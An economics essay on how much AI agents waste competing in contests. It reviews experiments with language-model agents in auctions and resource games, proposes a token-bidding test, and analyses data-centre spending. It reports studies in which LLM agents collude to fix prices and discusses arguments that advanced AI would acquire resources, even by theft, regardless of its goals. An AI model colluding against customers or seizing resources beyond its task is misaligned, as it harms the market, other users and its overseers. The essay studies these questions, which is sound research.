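Selection does not necessarily raise spending. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026), groups of four people divided a prize of 100 in proportion to their bids over many rounds. From time to time, a new person replaced either the lowest earner or someone chosen at random. The Nash equilibrium bid is 18.75 and the evolutionarily stable bid is 25. After the first three replacements, bids averaged 25.0 when the lowest earner had to leave and 27.7 when the choice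 was random. Selection thus brought bids close to the evolutionary prediction by reducing overbidding.

Contestants can also discover for themselves that bidding 25 has an advantage. Duffy and colleagues proved that, at r = 1, an agent that spends V/n never earns less than its rivals' average, whatever they do. If its rivals spend less than V/n on average, total spending is below the prize, so each dollar spent brings in more than a dollar and the agent earns more than their average because it spends more. If they spend more than V/n on average, each dollar loses money and the agent loses less because it spends less.

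### Which practices reward rank

When there are few rivals, total spending therefore depends heavily on whether a developer's methods reward rank or absolute return. The table gives the predicted total spending for two agents competing for a prize of 100 at r = 1.

| How the developer scores or selects agents | Total spending |
|---|---|
| By each agent's own profit, including its computing bill | 50 |
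| By each agent's profit minus its rival's | 100 |
| By replacing whichever of the two earns less on average | 100 |
| By replacing low earners among 100 agents that meet in random pairs | 50.5 |
| By wins alone, ignoring the computing bill | As much as the budget allows |

Agents that set prices or bid in markets usually belong in the first row. Bichler and colleagues describe sellers' algorithms in *Agentic Markets* as learning from the profit from each price they choose. Leaderboards, knockout tournaments and investors who move money to the best-performing fund all reward rank. Duffy and colleagues compare their experiment to firms that dismiss their lowest-ranked employees.

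Ranking encourages overspending only if the ranked agents compete with one another. A developer who tests trading agents in separate markets and keeps the best one selects for absolute profit, because no agent can lower another's score. The same is true of training methods that compare each attempt at a task with the average of other attempts, unless those attempts compete for one prize.

How often the developer compares earnings also matters. After a single contest for an indivisible prize of 100, the winner has earned more than the loser unless it spent at least 100 more. Selecting agents after every contest therefore comes close to rewarding wins alone. An agent's spending counts against it only if the developer averages earnings over many contests.

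An owner who cares only about money has no reason to choose a relative objective. In Leininger's example, one agent maximizes its relative payoff and its rival maximizes its own payoff. For a prize of 100, the first spends 44 and earns 22, while the second spends 22 and earns 11. The first agent would have earned 25 if both had maximized their own payoffs. If both maximize relative payoff, they earn nothing. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) proves more generally that mutual spite can only lower contestants' actual payoffs, while mutual altruism can only raise them.

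### Learning to hold back

Agents that compete repeatedly can earn more than they would in the equilibrium of a single contest. If two agents each spend 5 on a prize of 100 in every round, each earns 45 per round instead of the equilibrium 25. One of them could raise its spending to 17 and earn 60 once, but if its rival then spends 25 in every later round, it can earn at most 25 per round. Continuing to spend 5 is worthwhile if the agent values a payoff in the next round at 43 percent or more of the same payoff now.

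Economists have mostly studied this possibility in pricing, where learning algorithms can settle on high prices without any agreement between their owners. This algorithmic collusion harms customers, but the same restraint in a rent-seeking contest would save resources. The two settings are closely related because, as Elkind and colleagues note, a Tullock contest is mathematically a form of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price.

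The folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, says that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. In a contest, an agent can guarantee itself only about zero, so the outcomes range from almost no spending to almost complete dissipation. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a version for learning algorithms. One of these is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each action in each situation, and updates the entries as payoffs arrive. Q-learners keep to a given pattern of restraint with high probability under these conditions:

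- They give enough weight to future payoffs.
- They observe one another's actions and can base their choices on a fixed number of recent rounds.
- After any recent history, an agent that departs from the pattern does strictly worse.
- Their tables start close to the values that the pattern implies.
- They update their tables in small enough steps.

Because of the fourth condition, the theorem shows that restraint can last once agents have nearly learned it, but not that agents starting from scratch will learn it. The theorem applies equally to wasteful patterns that meet the conditions.

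Memory matters because an agent can't punish a rival for something it doesn't remember. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that Q-learners without memory can keep prices high for a long time but eventually drift to the ordinary equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports Possnig's result that, in repeated Cournot competition, algorithms that condition on more than the last period's price reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability.

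Owners may also have reasons to choose algorithms that compete less aggressively. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), owners choose how often their Q-learners try random actions. Every equilibrium of that choice is collusive, although too much experimenting weakens the collusion. The proof covers only Q-learners that face other Q-learners.

Restraint can be harder to learn in contests than in these models. An agent that sees only whether it won can't tell whether it lost to a rival's extra spending or to bad luck, and newcomers can take advantage of others' low spending before anyone punishes them.

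Agents that maximize relative payoff also gain nothing from restraint. If two of them cut their spending from 50 to 5, each becomes 45 richer, but neither gets ahead of the other. At r = 1, the threat of punishment can't deter them from spending V/n, since an agent that spends that much can never fall behind its rivals' average. Training that rewards rank among a few rivals therefore raises spending in each contest and removes the incentive to learn restraint.

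## How language-model agents behave when they compete

In theory, agents that learn from their own payoff spend about the equilibrium amount, and agents selected for beating a few rivals spend more. It isn't obvious which description fits an agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such an agent usually gets its objective from a prompt, the written instructions for its task, so it can pursue profit in one contest and try to win another however much it spends.

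Nobody appears to have published a direct test of premise 3, which would measure how much language models spend in a Tullock contest. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and found none that used Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. A few researchers have run all-pay or dollar auctions between models without a human comparison group. Most other evidence comes from ordinary auctions, shared resources and markets.

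### Auctions in which the losers also pay

*Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest test of an all-pay auction. Three agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 models competed for 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. In each round, each agent learned what the prize was worth to it, a random amount between $0 and $99, and bid without seeing the other bids. The researchers prompted the agents to maximize long-run profit. After each round, the agents saw all the bids and could revise their plans.

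Of the 225 bids, 213 were below the agent's own valuation, 10 were equal to it and 2 were above it. Equilibrium bids are also below the valuation, so bidding below it is not necessarily restraint. With three bidders, an agent that values the prize at v should bid 2v³/(3 × 99²), which is $8.50 at a valuation of $50 and about $50 at a valuation of $90.

Agents that followed this formula would together spend $49.50 on average, or two-thirds of the winner's average valuation. If each agent instead bid 90 percent of its valuation, together they would spend 1.8 times the winner's average valuation, even though every bid would be below the bidder's own valuation. The share of bids below valuation therefore can't show whether the agents overbid.

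The agents generally bid lower in the all-pay auction than in the three other formats that Shah and colleagues tested, but the difference from the first-price auction, where only the winner pays its bid, was not statistically significant. An agent with a valuation of $50 should bid $33 in the first-price auction, almost four times as much as in the all-pay auction. Models that bid as they would in an ordinary auction would therefore overspend heavily in an all-pay auction, where losers also pay.

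The only dollar auctions between language models date from October 2023, when Broadley and Huang ran 50 games between pairs of GPT-3.5 agents for *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*. Bids rose in steps of 5 cents, and the agents could send each other messages. In the 30 games that finished, the agents rarely bid more than $1 for the dollar. Broadley and Huang read 11 of the conversations closely. Six included a proposal to split the winnings, and two of those proposals succeeded.

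The prompt had suggested forming agreements. When it didn't mention communication, the agents played independently. Of the 50 games, 20 never finished, mostly because the agents were still talking after 30 messages. Those conversations used computing power without anyone winning the dollar, and measuring waste by the bids alone would leave that out.

Broadley and Huang also tried the game informally in ChatGPT, with a person playing the other bidder. The model repeatedly bid up to $1, stopped and lost its dollar. Reminding it of its losses didn't seem to help. The model seems to have treated the value of the prize as a ceiling on its own bid, whereas bidders in the usual dollar-auction trap go past that value. A ceiling limits escalation, but two bidders can still spend almost twice the value of the prize before either reaches it.

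Ferraz and Houf tested people against agents that imitated human bidding but were not language models. In the first round, the median closing price was about 75 points when a person faced an agent and 47 when two people played. By the third or fourth round, prices against agents had fallen below those between people. Over the whole match, facing an agent lowered the median price by 9.3 points, with the descriptions of the opponent held constant.

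People's contribution to the price hardly changed, so the lower prices seem to have come from the agents' bids. Some human pairs cooperated by taking turns winning at low prices. Despite their lower prices, pairs with an agent seldom did this, which helps explain why both sides rarely finished with a profit.

Two other sources offer little evidence on how much agents spend. *Model Performance Leaderboard*, an online ranking, lists average all-pay bids of 29.6 for Claude Haiku, 26.2 for Gemini Flash and 34.4 for GPT Mini. It doesn't give the prize or the number of bidders, so the dissipation ratio can't be calculated. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament, where players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. Because the total is fixed, the tournament doesn't show how much players would choose to spend.

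### Auctions in which only the winner pays

In an ordinary auction, the winner's payment is a transfer to the seller, so the bids don't dissipate the rent. Auctions can still show what kinds of mistakes models make.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the prize is worth to you is best whatever the others do. Suppose the prize is worth $60 to you. If the highest rival bid is $50, bidding $45 means missing a $10 profit. If the highest rival bid is $65, bidding $70 wins the prize at a $5 loss.

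Shah and colleagues compared their agents' bids in this auction with those of people in an earlier experiment by Kagel and Levin:

| Bid | GPT-4 agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Below the valuation | 66% | 6% |
| Equal to the valuation | 22% | 27% |
| Above the valuation | 12% | 67% |

The people bid in groups of five and the agents in groups of three, and the human study counted a bid within 5 cents of the valuation as equal to it. These differences seem too small to explain why most people bid too high and most models bid too low.

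Shah and colleagues suggest that the models are more loss-averse than people. Their agents, like people, bid above equilibrium in the first-price auction. This fits risk aversion, because a higher bid raises the chance of winning but lowers the profit from a win. Loss aversion and risk aversion should both reduce spending in a contest where losers pay. If these traits explain the auction results, language models should overbid less than people do in laboratory contests.

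The agents may also have made mistakes unrelated to any stable preference. Their bids varied widely, and some of the variation was deliberate. One agent planned to bid 65 percent of its valuation and add occasional random bids to make itself harder to predict. Low random bids do little damage in an ordinary auction. In a contest, bidders pay even when they lose, and with many rivals even moderately large random bids can add up to more than the prize.

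Models do overpay when they are unsure what the prize is worth. In a common-value auction, the prize has the same value for everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of it. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, a mistake called the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues found the winner's curse among their agents and, as with people, it was worse in larger groups.

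*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports the same mistake for agents running ChatGPT and DeepSeek against simulated rivals. The agents bid somewhat less than their estimates, but still bid too aggressively when those estimates were high. The same error could raise spending in a contest for a prize of uncertain value, where the losers would also bear the extra expense.

### Requests for a scarce resource

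In several experiments from 2026, agents share a resource that can't serve all of them at once. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had agents decide each round, without communicating, whether to request one unit. The main comparison used four agents and enough capacity for two. If no more than two agents made a request, those who did scored +1 and the others −1. If three or four did, the system overloaded, and those who made a request scored −1 and the others +1.

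The system overloaded in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and in 53.8 percent with smaller models from the same three developers. It would have overloaded in 31.25 percent of rounds if every agent had flipped a coin.

Mori and Johnson chose the coin flip as their standard because it suits an engineer who wants to protect the system, but self-interested agents wouldn't flip coins. If the other three agents do, a request succeeds half the time, while holding back scores a point only one time in eight, so the fourth should always make a request.

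In the equilibrium where all four agents are equally likely to make a request, each does so about 65 percent of the time, and the system overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models overloaded the system at close to this rate, so their overloads need not reflect poor reasoning. The larger models overloaded it much more often. But the runs with larger and smaller models may also have differed in their personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may explain only part of the gap.

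The personality prompts had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three with capacity for one, all using larger models, Mori and Johnson gave every agent the same short description:

| Description in the prompt | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious and prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Does the opposite of what most will do | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic that there will be room | 89% |

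The equilibrium rate for this version is 50 percent, so one or two sentences were enough to move the agents from far below equilibrium to far above it.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents built on very small models, the largest about a quarter the size of the biggest GPT-2 model of 2019. Each model was given the number of agents that had made requests in each recent round and predicted the number for the next round. Separate code turned the prediction into a probability of making a request. In the more sophisticated populations, the agents used different models and adjusted to their results, and in one version they also formed groups.

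These populations overloaded the system more often than the simplest one when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less often when it was higher. However, the simplest population is a demanding baseline. Each of its agents makes requests with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, so it is already calibrated to the resource, while the others have to adapt.

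Johnson also reports that some agents profit from scarcity. With capacity for one, the most successful group won in 84 percent of rounds even though the system overloaded in 91.5 percent. A request can succeed only in the other 8.5 percent, so most of those wins were points for holding back during an overload, when the agents got none of the resource.

Overload differs from rent dissipation. Suppose four agents can request a system's two units, worth 50 each, for free. If all four do and the system fails, a value of 100 is lost, but D is 0 because nobody spent anything to win. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the winner may get full use of a prize worth 100 while the bidders' combined spending averages 100.

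Agents in these games also can't improve their chances by spending more. Johnson notes that each attempt uses battery power and computing, but the scoring rule deducts one point for either a failed request or a mistaken decision to hold back. The game would become a contest if agents could improve their odds by paying to send many requests, as the arbitrage bots on Base do. The overload results show that models can fail to coordinate, but someone would have to run that version to find out how much they would spend.

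### Holding back

Models often compete less fiercely when they meet the same rivals repeatedly. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* found that agents setting prices in a repeated market kept them above the competitive level, and it extends the result to first-price auctions between two agents that value the prize equally. In the equilibrium of a single auction, both agents bid the full value and make no profit, so they gain if they both keep their bids low. After each round, an agent learned whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. This makes it easier to notice when a rival starts bidding higher, and in theory restraint depends on noticing this.

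Other agents agreed openly to fix prices. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could exchange messages. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 differed greatly between models, including models from the same developer:

| Developer | Model | Share of games | Model | Share of games |
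|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 75% | Grok 3 Beta | 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 71% | V3 | 26% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 51% | GPT-4o | 23% |

The models on the left write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. That may help them find and maintain an agreement, although Grok 3 Mini Beta reached only 30 percent with its reasoning set to high. The scores measure how collusive another model rated each game, not how much the agents earned by colluding.

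Some apparent restraint comes from the agents' instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents bidding for a network resource over ten rounds gradually reduced their bids and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. But their prompt set low-bid cooperation as the goal, recommended signaling it by bidding below the equilibrium amount, and included an instruction to punish a rival that took advantage. The models could carry out this strategy, including waiting for the rival to see a signal before retaliating, but the experiment doesn't show that they would choose it themselves.

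Models have also cooperated without repeated play. Brookins and DeBacker, whose experiment Teo cites, tested GPT-3.5 in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The model cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. In a contest, the same tendency would push spending below equilibrium and count against premise 3.

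### What changes the results

**Model generation.** Newer or more capable models do not always play closer to equilibrium. Kitadai and colleagues, also cited by Teo, found that agents with better reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game than to human behaviour. But in Mori and Johnson's main comparison, the smaller models were close to the equilibrium overload rate and the larger ones were well above it. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms choose how much to produce and invest. Against a rival that always played the equilibrium strategy, GPT-4 settled on the best response more reliably and quickly than the later GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The comparison used three runs per model.

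Teo theorizes that language models should play close to equilibrium because their training data includes the solutions to well-known games, which they can reproduce without calculating. People depart from textbook solutions because they can't do the full calculation and use shortcuts instead. Under this theory, a model in a standard Tullock contest would reproduce the formula and bid the equilibrium amount.

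Agents' bids in second-price auctions are a problem for this theory. The best strategy is to bid one's exact valuation, which is among the best-known results in economics and needs no arithmetic, yet Shah and colleagues' agents did so only 22 percent of the time. Perhaps GPT-4 knew the rule but failed to connect it to the auction in the prompt, and newer models may make that connection more reliably. Even then, the theory would explain little about contests that don't resemble a textbook problem. In real rivalries over compute or market access, contestants are seldom told what the prize is or how strongly spending affects the chance of winning.

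Shah and colleagues found that changing the prompt's language, currency or style of instructions did not qualitatively change how agents bid. Agents bid much closer to the theoretical prediction when told to consider whether a different bid would earn them more, given what the others do. They played badly when falsely told to bid half their valuation, although they kept trying other strategies once the advice failed.

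Wording seems to matter when it changes the agent's goal or its understanding of the game. Broadley and Huang's final prompt made winning the primary objective and mentioned costs only in the rules. In a contest, such an instruction could encourage high spending for the same reason that rewarding only wins in training could. A user who asks an agent to get a contract without saying what it is worth gives much the same instruction.

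Most of the experiments on bidding and requests used groups of two to four agents. People in contests don't lower their bids enough as rivals join. No comparable set of experiments varies the number of language models in a Tullock contest. However, the winner's curse does get worse for language models in larger groups, which suggests that they too may adjust too little to the number of rivals. Restraint should also be harder to maintain in a large group, since any one agent can undo it.

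Offering a language model money doesn't seem to affect its performance as it does people's. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Some prompts promised payment for each correct answer. Neither this promise nor an instruction to behave like a human participant had a detectable effect on accuracy.

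Stakes inside the game can still affect how models behave. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, models played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Their choices varied predictably with the amount at stake and with whether the opponent was a person or an AI. A model can use an amount stated in the rules to work out its best move, but it can't use a promised payment for anything in the task. In a test of contest spending, what an agent spends should therefore reduce what it can do later.

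### An experiment that would settle the matter

Tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and developers bill for, would be a suitable currency for such a test. Each agent would start with a million tokens and could bid any number of them in a Tullock contest with r = 1 for a prize of another million.

After the contest, the agent uses its remaining tokens on a long series of similar tasks, and its score is the number it solves, so tokens spent on the contest can't go to productive work. The series must be long enough that the last token is worth as much as the first, because otherwise the agent would have a reason to bid as if it were risk-averse. The tokens it uses to decide its bid should come out of the same million and count as spending.

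Groups of two, four and nine would match the human experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, and would separate the main explanations. The table gives the dissipation ratio that each kind of behaviour would produce:

| How agents choose their bids | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| To maximize their own payoff | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| To maximize relative payoff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
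| As people did in the experiment | 0.65 | 1.21 | 2.93 |
| At random, between zero and the prize | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |

An experiment with only two agents could not distinguish concern for relative payoff from random bidding, because both produce a ratio of 1. With nine agents, the two predictions are far apart. Looking at individual bids would also help, because at r = 1 an agent that cares only about its own score should never bid more than 250,000 tokens, whatever it believes about its rivals. A higher bid would indicate either a mistake or another objective.

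Varying the contest's decisiveness, r, would show whether agents respond to the rules. With two agents, the equilibrium ratio of total spending to prize value is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.75 at r = 1.5. Agents that bid by habit would spend about the same in both cases. An all-pay auction should be a separate condition because its equilibrium ratio is already 1.

The basic prompt should give each agent the goal of maximizing its own score, without mentioning equilibrium, cooperation or winning. Other versions could make the goal beating its rivals or simply winning. One version should present the same contest as an unfamiliar business problem. If agents spend differently when only the story changes, they were probably relying on a remembered solution. Teo also proposes rewording games to test for this.

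Some groups should compete only once and others for 30 rounds, with and without messages between agents. This would separate overbidding from learned restraint, which could otherwise cancel out in an average. Current flagship models from several developers should be tested in both identical and mixed groups. GPT-4 should also be included so the results can be compared with earlier work.

Agents in one group react to each other, so each group counts as one observation. If the dissipation ratio varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 22 groups of four would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an average of 1 from the equilibrium ratio of 0.75. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for under $400. Letting agents use up a million tokens each would cost more, but the bids themselves need no computing. A smaller allowance would also work if the prize shrank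 with it.

Premise 3 would hold if groups that maximize their own score spent at least the equilibrium share on average. It would fail for repeated rivalries if the same agents spent that share against strangers but bid less when they met the same rivals again. If they spent more than that share only when prompted to win, the instruction would be causing the extra spending, and their owners could change it.

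## When buying compute and energy counts as dissipation

In the proposed token experiment, waste would be easy to measure because every token an agent bids is used up and serves no other purpose. Ordinary purchases of computing are harder to judge. A company that buys $1 million of chips may resell them later, use them to serve customers, or pay a price so high that much of the money becomes the chip maker's profit. So Premise 4, that the spending uses up real compute and energy, can be true of some purchases and not others.

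Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Is the cost sunk, so that the buyer can't get the money back? Electricity is gone once a chip has used it, but the buyer can sell the chip.
2. Does the payoff come from outdoing rivals? A trading agent needs to be faster than other trading agents. An agent translating a manual only needs enough computing to finish the job.
3. Does the purchase create value for others? Chips bought to win a race may also run a service that people want.
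4. Is it a real cost or a transfer to suppliers?

Spending counts as dissipation to the extent that it is sunk, is meant to outdo rivals, produces nothing else of value and uses up resources. Most purchases meet these conditions only partly, so total spending is usually a poor measure of waste.

### Chips that keep their resale value

Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with r = 1 by buying chips. If the chips are worthless afterwards, each agent spends 25, and the total of 50 is lost.

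Now suppose that each agent can resell its chips for 60 percent of the purchase price, whether it wins or loses. A dollar of chips then has a net cost of 40 cents, so each agent keeps buying until another dollar of chips raises its expected winnings by 40 cents. Each therefore spends 100/(4 × 0.4) = 62.5. Together, the two agents spend 125 on chips, recover 75 by reselling them and lose 50, as before.

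| Share of the price recovered | Total purchases | Total resale value | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60% | 125 | 75 | 50 |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |

Resale works like a discount on effort, and a discount for both sides leaves D unchanged. An observer who counted only purchases would conclude that the agents had spent more than the prize was worth. Chip purchases can therefore rise sharply without the contest becoming more wasteful.

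Energy use rises with purchases. Suppose 30 cents of every dollar goes to electricity and 70 cents to chips. If the chips have no resale value, the agents spend 50 in total, including 15 on electricity. If they can recover 60 percent of the chips' price, they spend 86, including 26 on electricity. They still lose 50 after resale, but electricity makes up more of that loss.

This assumes that the agents can pay for the larger purchases up front and that the resale price doesn't fall when both sell. If each agent has only 25, they buy chips worth 50 in total and lose 20, so resale does reduce waste when budgets are tight. One company can easily sell a used data centre to another, but if the whole industry loses interest at once, nobody recovers much.

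### When suppliers can't produce more

The calculation so far assumes that agents can buy as many chips as they like at a fixed price. In the short run, they often can't. Suppose only 100 chip-hours are for sale, and supplying each one uses 0.20 of electricity and other resources. Two agents compete for a prize at r = 1, and the price adjusts until they buy everything on offer:

| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 200 |
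|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 50 | 100 |
| Chip-hours used | 100 | 100 |
| Price per chip-hour | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Resources used up | 20 | 20 |
| Suppliers' profit | 30 | 80 |

D is 0.5 in both cases. But when the prize doubles, all the extra spending goes to suppliers, and the share of the prize lost to society falls from 20 to 10 percent.

This doesn't last if suppliers respond to the high price by expanding. Suppose they add capacity until the price falls to 0.40, which just covers the full cost of making and running the chips. Spending of 100 then buys 250 chip-hours, and all of that spending is a real cost, so rivalry raises prices first and resource use later. People can also compete for the suppliers' profits, as they can for bribes.

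Even with a fixed number of chips, the contest can harm other users. If rival trading agents outbid a hospital for computing time, the hospital's work doesn't get done, even though the contest adds no chips and uses no extra power.

### Wanting resources without having a rival

Agents may also acquire compute and energy for reasons unrelated to any contest. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot has a reason to get more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) because they all help with playing chess, as they do with almost any other goal.

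This argument applies even to a robot with no rivals, which would still have reason to acquire more computing power if that improved its chess. Acquiring it may be dangerous for people who need the same resources, but it isn't rent dissipation. Dissipation is only the amount an agent buys beyond what it would buy if it had no rivals.

Suppose an agent that spends x on compute can do useful work worth 12√x. On its own, it would spend 36, since beyond that another dollar of compute produces less than a dollar of work. If two such agents also compete for a prize of 100 at r = 1, and the same compute counts towards both the work and the contest, each spends 78. The last dollar each agent spends brings in 68 cents of useful work and 32 cents of expected winnings.

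The contest wastes only 16, even though the agents together spend 156 and the prize is worth 100. They would have spent 72 without the contest, and the extra 84 of compute that rivalry added did useful work worth 68. If the compute had been useful only for the contest, the waste would have been 50.

Agents compete for a generally useful resource when it goes to whoever reaches it first. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that the advantage of moving first would push AI systems to be the first to explore any new region of space. It also lists ways of getting resources that others already hold, including trade and theft. Trade leaves both sides better off, but theft leads to the waste Tullock described, in which thieves spend money on tools and householders spend it on locks.

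The same text predicts that AI systems will try to use resources efficiently. Such efficiency doesn't prevent dissipation, because agents that use all their compute and energy efficiently still spend the equilibrium amount on the contest.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson took a race for unclaimed resources to its extreme in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The paper asks what would happen if a civilization spread through space for so long that only the fastest colonists remained at the frontier. Its colonists land at "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while and then launch "seeds" to settle other oases further out. The main assumptions are:

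- Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land takes everything.
- Colonies differ in what they want, or their wants can change, and each is free to act on its own preferences.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- The process has gone on long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

Suppose a typical frontier colony launches 1,000 seeds and 10 of them survive to found new colonies. A colony that launched earlier, before it had grown as much, might have only 5 survivors. Its descendants would still multiply and would reach the next oases first. Another colony could get further ahead by accepting only 3 survivors. The frontier stops speeding up only when each colony has one surviving seed on average, because any faster strategy would then die out. A colony that launches 1,000 seeds at that point expects to lose 999 of them.

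Colonists here trade their surplus growth for speed until no surplus is left, just as free entry uses up the profit in an ordinary contest. This race can happen even if no colony wants it, because colonies that prefer a slower pace fall behind.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the frontier waste resources by using some up on speed and passing over others that can't support rapid growth. In the model, colonists left behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson suggests this could explain why the stars around us look unused even if colonists once passed this way.

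By the four questions, this is close to pure dissipation. The lost seeds are gone, they were sent to arrive before others, they benefit nobody, and no supplier receives money for them. But this conclusion depends on the paper's assumptions. Hanson says that the paper hardly considers slower waves of colonists with different preferences, and he leaves property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies for later work. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

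On Earth, the first of these assumptions usually fails. Data centres stand on land that somebody owns and run on chips and electricity that somebody sells. A company can't take these inputs just by arriving first, and part of what it pays for them is a transfer.

### The data-centre build-out

A handful of technology companies make the largest current purchases of computing. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a total of $1 trillion in 2027.

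The companies have promised to spend much more in later years. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in commitments by these four and Oracle, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Some of the money is for things other than data centres. Meta's figure includes consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. Adding the commitments to capital expenditure would count some of the money twice, because many of them will become capital expenditure when the equipment arrives.

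*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That was roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and three times the estimate for Bitcoin mining. The agency projects that data centres' use will more than double by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

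Electricity is still a small part of the expense, unlike in Bitcoin mining. At $100 per megawatt-hour, 415 terawatt-hours would cost about $42 billion, or 6 percent of what the four companies expected to invest in 2026. An estimate of waste in AI based only on energy would omit most of the resources a contest might use up.

These figures could mean that each company is spending to avoid falling behind the others. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion the year before. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Meta told investors that its AI model Muse is very expensive to run, and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Without rivals, Meta might wait for those savings before offering the model widely, but users could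 get used to a competitor's model in the meantime.

**Investment that meets demand.** The other reading is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth at both companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 would not fully meet demand, according to 中财网's *科技巨头承诺2.4万亿投资AI数据中心* (2026). Amazon also told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when presenting its results. However, executives have good reason to emphasize paying customers when they talk to shareholders.

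Negative cash flow fits both readings, because any business that builds quickly pays for its buildings before they earn anything. Jassy's explanation also fits both. Jassy said it would be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". That could mean that customers need the capacity now, or that they would go to a rival if Amazon took its time.

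The four questions give a mixed answer:

*Sunk costs.* About 65 percent of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with expected lives of 7 to 40 years. Long lives show that the assets will remain useful, but not what their resale value would be. Leases can also be sunk costs. Nearly half of Meta's commitments of more than $800 billion are for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some requiring payments for 30 years. If Meta stopped needing the space, its loss would depend on whether it could find another tenant.

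Some of the companies' revenue growth comes from new uses of computing, and some comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor. Only the revenue from those customers is a prize that one company wins at another's expense. Training models is also more like a contest than serving customers is. When several companies train similar models at the same time, each additional model adds less value than it cost, although users may gain from lower prices.

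*Value for others.* Customers who rent computing presumably expect it to be worth at least what they pay, so the build-out is very different from Bitcoin mining, where extra guesses don't produce extra coins. But customers may be renting the computing for a contest with each other. If rival trading firms double their use of a cloud service, the waste occurs among those firms, even though the cloud company sees healthy demand.

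Part of capital expenditure is a transfer, because it includes the profits of chip makers, builders and landowners. Microsoft lowered its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests that money can't always buy more capacity quickly. When supply is that tight, some of the extra spending probably raises prices without adding computers.

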